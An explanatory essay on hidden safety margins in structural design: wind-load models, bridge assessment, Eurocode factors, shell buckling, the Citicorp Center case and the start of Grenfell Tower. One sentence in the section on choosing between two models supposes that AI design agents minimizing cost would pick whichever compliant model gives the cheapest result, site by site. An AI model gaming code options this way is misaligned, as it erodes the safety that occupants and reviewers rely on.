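| All four | 0.62 | 4.22 | 1.20 | 0.70 |

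Replacing all four cut the average required strength by 38% and raised the average failure probability from about 1 in 33,000 to about 1 in 8,000 a year.

The standard values of the basic pressure and the exposure coefficient are too high by the same amount, so replacing either one removes the same safety margin. Replacing the standard pressure with site data also removes a large uncertainty, which almost makes up for the lost margin, and the failure probability hardly changes. The standard exposure coefficient was much less uncertain, so replacing it reduces uncertainty by less, and the failure probability triples. The standard structural factor has no such margin to lose, so a better estimate of it makes the building safer.

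With all four components replaced, the designer has to multiply the wind load by an extra 1.20 to restore the original safety, which raises the total factor from 1.5 to 1.8. The average required strength is still only 0.70 of the standard one, because the standard rules distribute strength badly. A minority of weak designs account for most of the average risk. With the better model, designers can identify these designs and strengthen them, and take strength away from buildings that have more than they need.

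The saving in material would be smaller than 30%. The bending strength of a rectangular beam of fixed width grows with the square of its depth, so a beam that needs 30% less strength can be only about 16% shallower. The study also left out serviceability requirements, such as limits on sag and sway. Where those limits already determine a member's size, lowering the required strength saves no material.

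### How much depends on the assumptions

Nobody knows the true 50-year wind load on a building, so the team had to assume how far each model is from it. They argue that the comparison is still fairly robust because they calculated the failure probability of both sets of designs using the same assumptions about how winds and materials vary. A mistake in those assumptions should distort both results in a similar way and largely cancel out when one is divided by the other. The same applies to the choice of typical buildings.

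This argument is good as far as it goes, but it doesn't cover the assumed errors of the wind models. The two sets of designs differ in those errors, and the team acknowledges that the results are sensitive to them. The exposure coefficient is the biggest worry because it has the largest effect on safety of the four, and Teichgräber says in his thesis that he could find no data to confirm Davenport's figures for it. The separate effects in the table multiply to about 3.95, close to the combined 4.22, so if the standard exposure coefficient were right on average, most of the increase in failures would probably disappear.

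The study also assumed very good site data. Its low uncertainty for basic pressure comes from weather stations with decades of records. A designer with only two or three years of measurements would give up the map's safety margin and gain much less certainty. The figures of 4.22 and 1.20 are therefore best read as an example, and Teichgräber and colleagues say that the right extra factor depends on the model the designer uses.

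### Old bridges

Traffic loads on bridges raise the same problem. For 27 concrete highway bridge designs, Teichgräber replaced the Eurocode's traffic model with a simulation based on measured German traffic. The new designs used 29% less steel on average, and their calculated probability of failure was much higher but still tiny.

Engineers often use such simulations to check old bridges, which may no longer meet the code because trucks have become heavier or more numerous. In *A study on the effects of hidden safety when assessing existing structures*, Teichgräber and Straub (2022) asked whether checking old bridges this way is equally risky. They modelled 10,000 hypothetical bridges and assumed that traffic loads had risen by 30% since construction. About 69% of the bridges passed the check, meaning that they were at least as strong as new ones designed with the simulation for the heavier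 traffic.

| Bridges | Average yearly probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Standard design, original traffic | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| New design based on the simulation | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Standard design, traffic 30% heavier | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Those that passed the check | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Those that failed the check | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The probabilities are unrealistically low because the study left out several uncertainties, but the comparison is still informative. New bridges designed with the simulation were about six times as likely to fail as standard ones. The old bridges that passed, however, were safer than the whole group had been under the original traffic.

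An engineer designing a new bridge can remove all the spare strength that the simulation reveals, but an old bridge keeps its steel whatever the calculation shows. Checking old bridges only separates those that are strong enough from those that aren't, and most that pass have some strength to spare.

It works poorly if the simulation is almost as uncertain as the standard model, because the engineer gives up the caution and learns little about which bridges are strong. Teichgräber and Straub consider this rare. But they varied only one assumption at a time, and they note that several unfavorable assumptions together could give a worse result.

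### Adjusting the factors in the new Eurocodes

European countries are now replacing the Eurocodes with a second generation. The new wind standard, part of *Eurocode 1* (2026), came out in March 2026 and replaces the 2005 version that Teichgräber and colleagues studied. It gives guidance on wind-tunnel tests and numerical modeling, mainly for buildings with unusual shapes or surroundings. The 2024 draft had an annex on deriving design values from tests and simulations. A second annex covered the probability distributions behind wind loads and how to calibrate the values. But both annexes were only informative, and each country could decide whether to apply them.

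The new concrete code, published in 2023, has a more direct rule. If designers know more than usual about the materials, the dimensions or the accuracy of the strength model, they can calculate their own partial factor for strength:

γ = e^(*αβV*) / *μ*

*β* is the target reliability index of 3.8, *α* is a fixed 0.8, *V* is the coefficient of variation of the strength, and *μ* is the average strength divided by the nominal strength. If *V* is 0.15 and *μ* is 1.10, the factor is 1.43. If better information reduces *V* to 0.12 and *μ* stays the same, the factor falls to 1.31. But if that information comes from a more accurate model that also removes a conservative bias, *μ* might fall to 1.00, and the factor would then be 1.44, about the same as at the start. The formula can account for both effects of a better model, as long as the designer updates *μ* as well as *V*.

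The formula's accuracy is less certain. *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete* (2026), a study funded by the German Committee for Structural Concrete, compares the formula with more exact methods. In one simple example, the formula gives a reliability index of 4.29 and a detailed simulation gives 3.57. If the simulation is right, the probability of failure is about twenty times what the formula implies. A second example gives a smaller gap, 4.98 against 4.56. These are only two invented examples, but in both the formula overstates the design's safety.

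Code writers also have to decide whether to count hidden safety margins when they calibrate load factors. When Köhler and colleagues calculated their higher wind factor of 1.94, they treated the wind model as almost unbiased, with true loads averaging 97% of calculated ones. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, found that official wind and snow maps give values that are too high in several countries. The existing factors met the reliability targets when they counted this bias but seemed too low when they ignored it, and they consider an increase unjustified and wasteful.

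Counting the bias shows more accurately how safe today's buildings are, but it also makes the safety factors depend on errors in the wind maps. If a country corrected its map and kept the factors, new buildings there would be less safe. This could well happen, because meteorologists are reassessing the wind data. *Extreme wind estimates for the Eurocode*, by van den Bosch, Wijnant and colleagues, reports that the current values rest on only fifteen years of measurements.

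### Choosing between two models

Two designers can satisfy the same clauses, with the same factor of 1.5, and produce buildings that differ in safety because one used the map and the other a wind tunnel. On Teichgräber and colleagues' figures, the wind-tunnel building is on average about four times as likely to fail. Its designer may well believe it is the safer one, since the wind tunnel gives a more precise answer. Teichgräber thinks working out a new factor is too much effort for most single projects, and would leave it to code writers or the developers of the better models, who could do it once for everyone.

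An extra factor would not be enough if designers could choose a model after seeing both results. The better model saves material safely only because it also adds strength where the standard load is too low. But where the site data show a higher load than the code, a designer who wants the cheapest building can go back to the standard model, which still complies, and use the site data everywhere else. Even with the extra factor of 1.20, the average building would then be less safe than under the standard rules. An engineer who has seen the site data might refuse to do this, but a program that only minimizes cost, as some AI design agents do, would do it whenever the code allowed both models.

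## Why optimized shells and columns can fail below their calculated strength

European wind rules contain hidden safety because their models usually overestimate the load. The standard calculation for thin shells and some columns errs on the unsafe side by overestimating their strength. It assumes a perfectly shaped structure, but real ones can carry much less than calculated, and optimizing the design often increases the difference.

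### Buckling

If you press on the ends of a thin plastic ruler, it hardly changes at first, then suddenly bows sideways. This is called buckling. The plastic has not yielded, and a stronger plastic of the same stiffness would buckle at the same load.

Thin curved walls buckle more violently. Bushnell (1981) explains in *Buckling of Shells* that a thin wall is far stiffer against squeezing along its surface than against bending, so a loaded shell stores a lot of energy while barely changing shape. When the shell buckles, that energy goes into bending the wall, which has to deform a great deal because bending absorbs so little.

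For a perfect cylinder with load pressing on its ends, theory gives the buckling stress as

σ = 0.605 *E* *t* / *r*

*E* is the material's stiffness, *t* is the wall thickness and *r* is the radius. A steel cylinder 2 meters across with a wall 1 mm thick should buckle at about 121 newtons per square millimeter, roughly half the stress at which ordinary steel yields. It should therefore carry 760 kN, the weight of about 77 tonnes.

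Real cylinders buckled at much lower loads than theory predicted. According to NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020), some early test cylinders buckled at only 10% of the theoretical load. Results varied widely even when the same researcher tested cylinders that were supposed to be identical. Between 1941 and 1950, researchers worked out that this happened mainly because the walls were not perfectly round and straight.

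### Koiter's relation

The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter had already developed a general theory of the problem in his 1945 doctoral thesis. He wrote it in Dutch, and NASA's English translation did not appear until 1967. Koiter studied what happens just after a structure starts to buckle.

Let λ be the load as a fraction of the perfect structure's buckling load, and let δ be the depth of the buckle. If the structure buckles equally easily in either direction, the load it can carry just after buckling is approximately

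λ = 1 + *b*δ²

The *post-buckling coefficient*, *b*, depends on the structure. If *b* is positive, as for a flat plate, the structure can carry more load as the buckle deepens. If *b* is negative, it can carry less and less, so it collapses under a constant load.

Now suppose that the structure starts with a slight flaw of depth ξ in the same shape as the buckle. The forces balance when

(1 − λ)δ + *b*δ³ = λξ

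For a negative *b*, the left side can't exceed a certain value, which it reaches when δ² = (1 − λ)/(−3*b*). As the load rises, this maximum shrinks while the right side grows. Once the two are equal, the structure can't support any more load. Substituting that value of δ gives Koiter's relation:

(1 − λ)^(3/2) = (3√3/2) · |ξ| · √(−*b*) · λ

If |ξ|√(−*b*) is 0.1, the right side is about 0.26λ. The two sides are equal when λ is about 0.68, so the structure fails at about 68% of the load calculated for a perfect one.

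| Flaw size, \|ξ\|√(−*b*) | Failure load, λ | Strength lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 32% |

Making the flaw ten times smaller reduces the loss only to about a quarter, so even careful manufacturing leaves a noticeable loss.

Engineers call this effect *imperfection sensitivity*. Bushnell (2011), in *Imperfection Sensitivity*, lists plain cylinders under end load and spheres under outside pressure among the most sensitive shells. Cylinders with stiffening ribs are moderately sensitive, and flat plates are not sensitive.

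Plain cylinders are even worse than the relation above suggests, because it assumes that the structure has only one way to buckle at the critical load. A plain cylinder has many buckling patterns at almost the same load, so a small dent almost anywhere is likely to match part of one of them. For a cylinder with ring-shaped ripples, Koiter later found a harsher rule. In the version that NASA uses, it is approximately

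(1 − λ)² = 2.48 ελ

where ε is the depth of the ripples divided by the thickness of the wall. Ripples a tenth as deep as the wall is thick reduce the strength to 61%, and ripples half as deep reduce it to 35%. On the steel cylinder above, the shallower ripples would be only 0.1 mm deep.

### How optimization brings buckling loads together

A thin-walled column can buckle in more than one way. The whole column can bow sideways, or its thin plates can ripple while the column stays straight. Engineers traditionally chose the dimensions so that both would happen at the same load. This seems efficient, because if the plates could carry twice the load that bows the column, some of their metal would be more useful elsewhere.

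Koiter and a colleague, Skaloud, questioned this rule in 1962. In 1972 the British engineer Michael Thompson argued more generally that optimization tends to make structures unstable, and he developed the argument with Giles Hunt. To save weight, the designer removes material wherever there is strength to spare, until several kinds of buckling have the same critical load. These kinds of buckling can then interact. A small ripple in the plates makes the column easier to bow, and a slight bow squeezes the plates on one side harder and deepens the ripples. The combination can be very sensitive to flaws even if each kind of buckling is harmless by itself.

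Bushnell describes how Professor van der Neut of Delft analyzed this for a simple column. Two flat plates, called flanges, carry all the load, and thin webs hold them apart. After the flanges ripple, they can still carry more load, but their stiffness against further shortening drops to about 41% of its original value. The load at which the column bows drops in proportion.

Suppose a column's flanges ripple at 100 kN, and the column would also bow at 100 kN if the flanges stayed flat. A perfect column carries the full 100 kN. In a real column, the flanges are slightly wavy from the start, and the waves deepen as the load rises. If the waves have reduced the flanges' stiffness by 20% by the time the load reaches 80 kN, the load needed to bow the column has also fallen to 80 kN, so the column fails.

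A column behaves much better when its two buckling loads are well separated. If its flanges would ripple only at 300 kN, the waves have hardly grown when the column bows at about 100 kN. If instead the flanges ripple at 100 kN and the column would bow at 300 kN, the bowing load falls to 41% of 300 kN, so the column can still carry about 122 kN.

Thompson, Tulk and Walker tested the idea on ribbed panels of epoxy plastic. They heated the panels, loaded them until they rippled, and cooled them so the ripples stayed. The ripples and an off-center load each weakened panels most when the panels were designed to ripple and bow at the same load.

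It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Thompson and Lewis recalculated the best dimensions for van der Neut's column with slightly wavy flanges, and found that in the best design the column bows at a somewhat lower load than the one at which the flanges ripple. But Crawford and Hedgepeth found little penalty for following the traditional rule in lattice columns and sandwich panels, though the designer still needs a margin for flaws. Tvergaard also found that larger flaws weaken ribbed panels much less than Koiter's theory of small flaws predicts. The traditional design is therefore often decent, as long as designers don't rely on its calculated strength.

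Optimization can also favor designs whose strength the formulas overestimate. Bushnell describes a cylinder with internal rings that had to withstand an outside pressure of 12.55 megapascals. A program used simple formulas for each kind of buckling to find a design close to the lightest possible, and the formulas predicted four kinds at exactly the required pressure. A more detailed program, which allowed the rings to bend, predicted that even a cylinder without imperfections would buckle at 11.35 megapascals, almost 10% below the requirement. It predicted a second buckling pattern at a pressure less than 2% higher. Because the design only just met all four limits, it had no spare strength to cover an error in any of the formulas.

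More generally, according to Bushnell, changes that raise a perfect shell's buckling load without adding material also tend to make it more sensitive to flaws. For example, putting the ribs on the outside of a cylinder instead of the inside raises the calculated load, but over a wide range of proportions it also makes flaws more damaging. Composite cylinders are most sensitive to flaws when their fibers lie close to the angle that gives the highest calculated load.

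### The knockdown factor

Engineers needed to design shells long before they could calculate the effect of flaws. They therefore worked out the load for a perfect shell and multiplied it by a *knockdown factor*, a number below one based on tests. The best-known factors come from NASA's design guide SP-8007, first published in 1965. For a plain cylinder under end load, the factor is

γ = 1 − 0.901(1 − e^(−φ)), with φ = √(*r*/*t*) / 16

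| Radius ÷ thickness | Knockdown factor, γ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 |
| 1,500 | 0.18 |

The steel cylinder 2 meters across has a radius-to-thickness ratio of 1,000. Its calculated strength of 760 kN therefore falls to 170 kN before the designer applies any ordinary safety factor. The reduction is larger for thinner walls because the same manufacturing process leaves flaws that are larger relative to the wall's thickness.

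The curve is a lower bound, so it runs under the scattered test results instead of through the middle. The data came mainly from about 200 compression tests between 1928 and 1960. NASA calls the curve a good lower bound for most of the results, so it does not quite cover them all.

Choosing a lower bound is a cautious judgment, but how cautious depends on how well the test cylinders were made. Until about 1950, researchers did not know how much the shape of the wall mattered, and many took no special care over it. Carefully made cylinders often reach 70 to 90% of the theoretical load, but a designer who uses the lower-bound curve assumes they are as badly made as the worst of the old ones.

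There is much less evidence for other kinds of shell. The recommendation for unstiffened cylinders with layers of different materials or fibers is based on tests of only twelve cylinders. For cylinders with closely spaced ribs, the 1968 edition of SP-8007 suggested multiplying the calculated strength by 0.75, but most designers use 0.65, based on the lowest result in a separate NASA review.

This caution adds weight. Schultz, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, optimized several composite shells using factors from 0.6 to 0.9. Depending on the type of shell, the choice of factor changed the weight per square meter by 6.1 to 19.6%. Schultz then analyzed the optimized designs using the measured shape of a real shell. The results suggested that the recommended factors were too cautious, so at least in these cases optimization had not made the shells dangerously sensitive to imperfections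 in their shape.

But a fixed factor can't tell a sensitive design from a robust one. Imagine two ribbed cylinders of the same weight:

| | Cylinder A | Cylinder B |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated strength if perfect | 1,000 kN | 1,100 kN |
| Strength with a factor of 0.65 | 650 kN | 715 kN |
| Real strength with flaws | 800 kN | 660 kN |

The factor of 0.65 lowers both calculated strengths by the same proportion, so it never changes which design looks better. A program that uses it will choose B, although A is actually stronger, and B will fail below even its reduced calculated strength. This matters more for a ribbed or composite cylinder, which has many dimensions to adjust, than for a plain one of a given material and size, where the designer can change little except the thickness.

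### NASA's 2020 revision

NASA revised SP-8007 in 1968 and again in November 2020. The 2020 edition keeps the old curve but acknowledges that it can be too conservative for modern aerospace structures, because manufacturers now make them more accurately. It recommends the curve mainly for early design, or where buckling doesn't control the design.

The new edition adds two other methods. Almroth and colleagues proposed one of them in 1970. It takes the flaw size implied by the old curve and uses Koiter's theory to calculate how that flaw would affect a ribbed or composite cylinder. This at least accounts for some designs being less sensitive to flaws than others. Engineers used the method for the Space Shuttle's external fuel tank.

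The other method replaces the general factor with a detailed computer model that includes measured flaws, uneven loading and features such as joints and openings. NASA recommends that the model's predictions come within about 10% of validation test results. A similar analysis of the Shuttle's booster rockets let engineers save weight and keep the Shuttle on the launch pad in stronger winds. This method takes much more work, and NASA repeatedly warns that it does not replace engineering judgment.

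### Optimizing with the flaws included

The obvious reply to Thompson is to put the flaws into the optimization problem. A program can then look for the cheapest structure that is strong enough with a flaw in it:

minimize *c*(θ), subject to *P*_max(θ, ξ) ≥ *P*_d

As before, θ stands for the design choices and *c* for their cost. *P*_max is the largest load the structure can carry with a flaw ξ, and *P*_d is the required load. A design that is too sensitive to flaws no longer looks good, because the program calculates its reduced strength.

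Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, worked through the simple case of a square column fixed at its base. The designer chooses the column's width and the strength grade of its material. They assumed cost is proportional to the grade times the volume.

The cheapest design for a flawless column buckles and crushes at exactly the load it has to carry. But real columns lean a little. By the simpler of two strength formulas, a lean of 5 mm per meter reduces the strength of a column 20 times as long as it is wide to about 55% of the required load, and that of a column half as slender to about 67%.

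They then required the column to carry the full load while leaning by a given amount, and minimized both its cost and its sensitivity to leaning. The best design was as thick as possible and used the weakest material allowed. Minimizing sensitivity is useful because the real lean may be larger than the assumed one. The exact result depends on their assumption about cost, and they call the study preliminary. But it shows that a program can avoid the trap once the lean is included in the problem.

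Ohsaki and Ikeda (2007), in *Stability and Optimization of Structures*, take this approach much further. They find it ironic that optimizing a structure can make it dangerous, but they show that it doesn't have to. One of their optimized domes, built from straight bars, is less sensitive to flaws than an unoptimized dome. They also give methods for designing against the most damaging flaw and for calculating how buckling loads vary when the flaws are random.

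### Choosing which flaw to include

Someone still has to decide which flaws the program considers. Even a search for the worst flaw needs a list of possible flaws and a limit on their size, and treating flaws as random requires statistics about them. *Optimization of Imperfection‐Sensitive Structures* (1989) optimizes a column on an elastic foundation with random deviations in its shape. The deviations significantly affected the best design, but the study had to assume how they vary along the column.

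Measurements of existing structures help designers predict the flaws in similar new ones. NASA reports a scan of a metal section of a rocket tank, 8.4 meters across and welded from eight curved panels. The wall bent inward at all eight welds, by as much as 23 mm, while the skin between them was about 2.3 mm thick. Other cylinders made from panels have similar patterns. But NASA says that understanding the range of likely flaws is "not always possible for new structural concepts".

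When a shell's flaws haven't been measured, NASA suggests modeling them with the shapes in which the perfect shell would buckle, at various depths. This gives a useful idea of how sensitive a design is to flaws. But real flaws usually have other shapes, and NASA admits that the choice can be somewhat arbitrary. An optimized design may be strong against every flaw modeled but weak against one that was left out, because the program can remove material that only helps against the missing flaw. The same problem arises with any incomplete set of checks.

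The flaw that a calculation leaves out may even be visible in the drawings. Bushnell describes a payload shroud, the shell that protects a satellite during launch, that buckled unexpectedly in a test. Its wall was a flat skin with corrugated metal on the outside. The corrugations stopped near one joint, so the load shifted inward onto the skin, which buckled there. Bushnell points out that an analyst could have included this load shift exactly in a computer model, and that a thicker reinforcing plate at the joint could have dealt with it. A program that modeled only random dents would have shown no benefit from adding that plate, and might have made the metal at the joint thinner to save weight.

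## Citicorp Center and the engineer's duty beyond the code

In 1978 the engineer William LeMessurier concluded that his firm had overlooked a dangerous load on Citicorp Center, a new skyscraper in Manhattan. The tower was already full of tenants, and no rule required him to recheck its design. Engineering schools have taught the case as a model of professional conduct since it became public in 1995. More recent research suggests that the load may not have been dangerous.

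### The tower and its braces

Citicorp Center has 59 stories and is 279 meters tall. A church owned one corner of the site and would give up only the space above it, so LeMessurier and the architect, Hugh Stubbins, put the tower on a central core and four nine-story legs. Each leg stands under the middle of a side, and the tower's corners overhang by 22 meters. Behind the facade, diagonal braces eight stories high carry the wind load and about half the building's weight to the legs. Because the steel frame was unusually light, LeMessurier reduced swaying with a *tuned mass damper*, a 410-ton concrete block on springs at the top of the tower.

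LeMessurier had checked the braces for wind blowing straight at each face. This was the only calculation New York's building code required, according to *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), the *New Yorker* article that revealed the case.

The code may, however, have covered diagonal winds. The architect Kremer points out in *(Re)examining the Citicorp Case* that until late 1968 it required frames to resist wind "from any direction". He found no mention of diagonal winds in the code of the early 1970s, but the engineer Matthys Levy told him that the requirement was still implicit. Justia's *2006 New York Code* (2006) includes the sentence "Wind shall be assumed to act from any direction", and an undated New York City document that cites the 1968 code's wind table has a similar one. It is unclear whether that sentence was in force when LeMessurier's firm designed the tower. If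 it was, the firm may not have met the code.

### What LeMessurier calculated

In June 1978 a student phoned LeMessurier and said that his professor thought the columns were in the wrong place. Lee DeCarolis later identified himself as the caller. In *Citicorp Building* (2022), he recalls that he was a first-year architecture student and knew nothing about diagonal winds. Diane Hartley, an engineering student at Princeton, had separately calculated that such winds caused 42% more stress, according to AccuWeather, but she never spoke to LeMessurier.

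LeMessurier told the caller that the columns were in the best place to resist diagonal winds. He then decided the subject would suit a lecture to his students, and calculated the forces in the braces for wind at 45 degrees to the faces.

A diagonal push of 100 units is equivalent to a push of about 71 on each of two adjacent faces. If wind on either face loads every brace equally, the two effects add up to about 141 in half the braces and cancel in the rest. This matches LeMessurier's result of a 40% increase in four of the eight braces in each tier.

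LeMessurier had specified joints welded through the full thickness of the steel, which could have carried the extra force. But a few weeks earlier he had learned that the joints were bolted. The steel contractor had considered welding unnecessary and offered Citicorp a $250,000 credit for the change, and LeMessurier's New York office had accepted it in 1974. LeMessurier said nobody had told him. Robert McNamara, who managed the project in LeMessurier's main office, told Kremer that he and LeMessurier had discussed it. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, a review of Michael Greenburg's 2025 book on the case, suggests that the division of the work among several firms may be as much to blame as the bolts.

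The bolts were much more sensitive to wind than the braces were. The building's weight presses each joint together, the wind pulls it apart, and the bolts carry only the difference. If the wind pulls with 100 units of force and the weight presses with 75, the bolts carry 25. If the pull rises by 40% to 140, the bolts carry 65, which is the 160% increase Morgenstern reports. The National Bureau of Standards' example of a wall in the wind showed the same effect.

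The American Institute of Steel Construction's standard for column joints included a safety margin. LeMessurier's team had classified the braces as trusses, which were exempt from it, and had therefore used fewer bolts. The classification determined how much safety the rules required, as did Boeing's classification of an MCAS failure.

LeMessurier took his figures to Alan Davenport, whose laboratory in Canada had tested a model of the tower in a wind tunnel. Davenport's team said the increase could exceed 40% once the building began to vibrate. LeMessurier then checked each joint and found the weakest at the thirtieth floor. If it broke, the whole tower would fall. He estimated that a storm strong enough to break it would occur about once every 16 years, or once every 55 years if the damper was working. At those rates, the chance of such a storm within 50 years is about 96% without the damper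 and 60% with it. But the damper ran on electricity, and a storm could easily cut the power.

### The repair

LeMessurier told Citicorp on August 2 and city officials on August 8. Over the next two months, welders worked at night to attach steel plates five centimeters thick over more than 200 bolted joints, starting with the most critical. Citicorp installed emergency generators for the damper and hired forecasters to predict the wind four times a day. On September 1 Hurricane Ella headed for New York, but it then veered out to sea. LeMessurier estimated that by then the tower could survive a 200-year storm with the damper running.

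Once finished, the repair enabled the building to withstand a 700-year storm without the damper. Morgenstern calls the result one of the safest structures ever built. That seems too generous, because the American load standard has based the design of even ordinary buildings on a 700-year wind since 2010. According to LeMessurier, Citicorp put the cost at $4.3 million. It accepted $2 million from his side without going to court.

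### The reassessment

Four decades later, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) checked whether diagonal winds were the worst case (Park, Duthinh and colleagues, 2019, *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*). The original wind-tunnel data were confidential, so they used data from a Japanese test of a model with similar proportions. Sensors had recorded the pressure at hundreds of points on the model a thousand times a second. The team applied these pressures to a computer model of a tower like Citicorp Center and calculated the forces at each instant.

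| Largest effect | Wind on a face | Wind on a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Overturning moment (giganewton-meters) | 6.58 | 4.35 |
| Force in the most heavily loaded leg (meganewtons) | 104 | 74 |
| Share of its capacity used by the most heavily loaded brace checked | 82% | 61% |

Wind blowing against a face of the building was worse by every measure. One reason is that air swirling off the building's sides rocks it sideways, and in face winds this rocking had a larger effect than the direct push.

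In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, Duthinh later examined how LeMessurier could have reached the opposite conclusion. LeMessurier appears to have treated a corner wind as two steady face winds, both at full strength, which would double the force in some braces. But gusts on two faces do not peak together. Computers in 1978 could not track all the forces from moment to moment, so engineers had to combine averages and peaks by simpler rules. Under the current load standard, designers apply 75% of the specified load to two faces at once. By LeMessurier's reasoning, that would still put 150% of the face-wind force in the worst braces, so a designer using the standard rule today might also decide to strengthen them.

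Duthinh's NIST blog post *Blown Away* states that if the tower was safe in face winds, it was also safe in diagonal winds, whether bolted or welded. But the study by Park and colleagues doesn't establish that the tower was safe in face winds. They had no complete blueprints, so they chose their own member sizes, and they did not check the real bolts. Those bolts lacked the margin required for columns and may have been too weak for a strong wind from any direction. The Japanese model also stood alone in open terrain, whereas Citicorp Center has tall neighbors. Diagonal winds were probably not the governing case, but it is still uncertain whether the tower needed the repair.

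This complicates the usual moral, that a building that met the code would have killed people if one engineer had not looked further. McNamara and another senior colleague told Kremer that the firm had considered diagonal winds early in the design, and McNamara said LeMessurier had concluded they did not govern. If that is true and NIST is right, LeMessurier's first judgment was correct and his later recalculation was mistaken.

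He was still right to act on it. Even if he had believed there was only a 1 in 100 chance that his calculation was correct, the risk of collapse without the damper would have been about 1 in 1,600 a year, three times the British limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people. A few million dollars was a reasonable price for removing that risk.

### The secrecy

LeMessurier's and Citicorp's public statements are much harder to defend. In its press release of August 8, Citicorp said the engineers "have assured us that there is no danger". The bank and the city's acting building commissioner described the welding as a precaution based on new wind data. LeMessurier had suggested this explanation himself, after learning that likely wind speeds were slightly higher than the 1973 estimates. He also told *Engineering News-Record* that the tower had far more support than it needed. A newspaper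 strike then stopped the city's major papers from investigating further.

Meanwhile, the authorities prepared to evacuate 156 city blocks but planned to tell the people living and working there only if a dangerous storm approached. LeMessurier later defended the "white lies" as entirely moral because they spared people needless terror. Kremer objects that they also denied people the chance to decide for themselves whether to stay.

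In *Duty To Report Unsafe Conditions/ Client Request For Secrecy*, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered a hypothetical case almost identical to Citicorp's. It praised the structural engineer for reporting the flaw promptly and designing a repair, and accepted that avoiding panic was a legitimate concern. But it found that both he and the city engineer acted unethically by keeping the secret, because thousands of people were in danger for months with only an untested evacuation plan to protect them. The board said the structural engineer should have told his client that he would inform the authorities unless the client promptly produced a plan to inform them. NSPE's *Citicorp Center Lessons* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the real tower.

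This criticism stands despite the NIST study, because the people who kept the secret believed the danger was real. If anything, the study strengthens it, since secrecy kept independent wind engineers from questioning LeMessurier's calculation for 17 years. The builder Arthur Nusbaum made the best point in LeMessurier's favor when he asked why anyone would admit a mistake if the profession destroyed those who did. That is a reason to treat the engineer leniently, but the tenants could still have been told the truth.

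### How codes provide for judgment

Building codes let engineers depart from the rules if they can justify it. Section 104.11 of the International Building Code (104.2.3 in the 2024 edition), the model for most American building codes, requires officials to approve an alternative design if it "complies with the intent" of the code and is at least equivalent in strength and safety. Section 1.3.1.3 of the load standard, ASCE 7, allows a designer to replace the standard's usual procedures with analysis and testing that show comparable reliability, subject to independent peer review. These clauses give an official a reason to question an unusual design only when the designer asks to depart from the rules.

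New York now also requires peer review of some buildings that follow the ordinary rules. Under section 1617 of its building code, an independent engineer must review the structure of certain buildings, including any over 600 feet (183 meters) tall. The reviewer confirms that the design loads meet the code and recalculates a sample of the members and details. Citicorp Center's height alone would require such a review today. A reviewer might well have asked about diagonal winds, but might not have seen the later change from welds to bolts. The engineer of record keeps sole responsibility for the design.

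Professional ethics codes go further. When the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2007) considered what LeMessurier owed the public, it began with Canon 1 of its own code, which required engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Section I.1 of NSPE's code uses almost the same words. Under section II.1.a, engineers who are overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify their client and any other appropriate authority. Section II.1.c protects a client's confidential information except where the law or the code requires disclosure.

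Compliance with a building code does not necessarily protect the engineer of record from liability either. Under Section 288C of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, obeying a regulation "does not prevent a finding of negligence" if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. Engineers are usually judged by what a competent member of the profession would have done. Kremer argues that the tower's unconventional frame called for more than routine analysis, and notes that engineers had designed many other tall buildings for diagonal winds. That would have been a strong argument in court, but because of the settlement, no court had to consider it.

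### The check that no clause required

These provisions mostly apply while engineers are designing a building or after someone has recognized a danger. None specifically requires an engineer to go back to a finished design that seems to comply and look for what nobody checked.

New York City's code (2022) requires a new wind calculation for an old building when an alteration increases the area exposed to wind by more than 5% or permanently reduces the building's resistance to sideways forces by more than 20%. Both triggers are physical changes, whereas at Citicorp Center in 1978 only LeMessurier's understanding of the building had changed.

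LeMessurier began the calculation for a lecture. When the result surprised him, he went to New York to find out which winds his colleagues had considered and how they had sized the bolts. It would be hard for a code to specify in advance what engineers should look for in their finished designs, even if it required them to recheck those designs every ten years. LeMessurier knew where to look because a student had asked about the columns and a steel company, bidding for a different building, had complained about the cost of welding.

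## Grenfell Tower and products made to pass fire tests

LeMessurier rechecked a building that seemed to comply with the code. When contractors reclad Grenfell Tower, a 24-story block of flats in west London, between 2012 and 2016, the people responsible mostly relied on the fire ratings of the products they bought. On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire on the fourth floor spread to the new cladding, climbed the outside of the building and killed 72 people.

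The tower was built of concrete, which does not burn, but its new cladding was combustible. Each panel had a 3 mm core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two sheets of aluminum half a millimeter thick. The insulation behind the panels was plastic foam. The public inquiry's final report (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024) explains how the wall came to look acceptable under rules that required it to resist fire.

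### The law and the guidance

The law requires the external walls of a building to "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking into account its height, use and position. The regulations do not define "adequately". The government removed the word in 1991 and restored it in 1999, which left builders and building inspectors to decide how much resistance was enough. The requirement to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) leaves a similar decision to employers.

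Architects had asked since the 1920s for more freedom to use new materials and methods, and in 1985 the government cut the Building Regulations from 306 pages to 25. Most of the technical detail moved into Approved Document B, official guidance on how to meet the fire requirements. Designers could meet those requirements in other ways, and following the guidance did not guarantee that a wall was legal. H. L. Malhotra, a veteran of the government's Fire Research Station, wrote in 1986 that responsibility was shifting to designers and contractors, and that the consequences might take two or three decades to appear.

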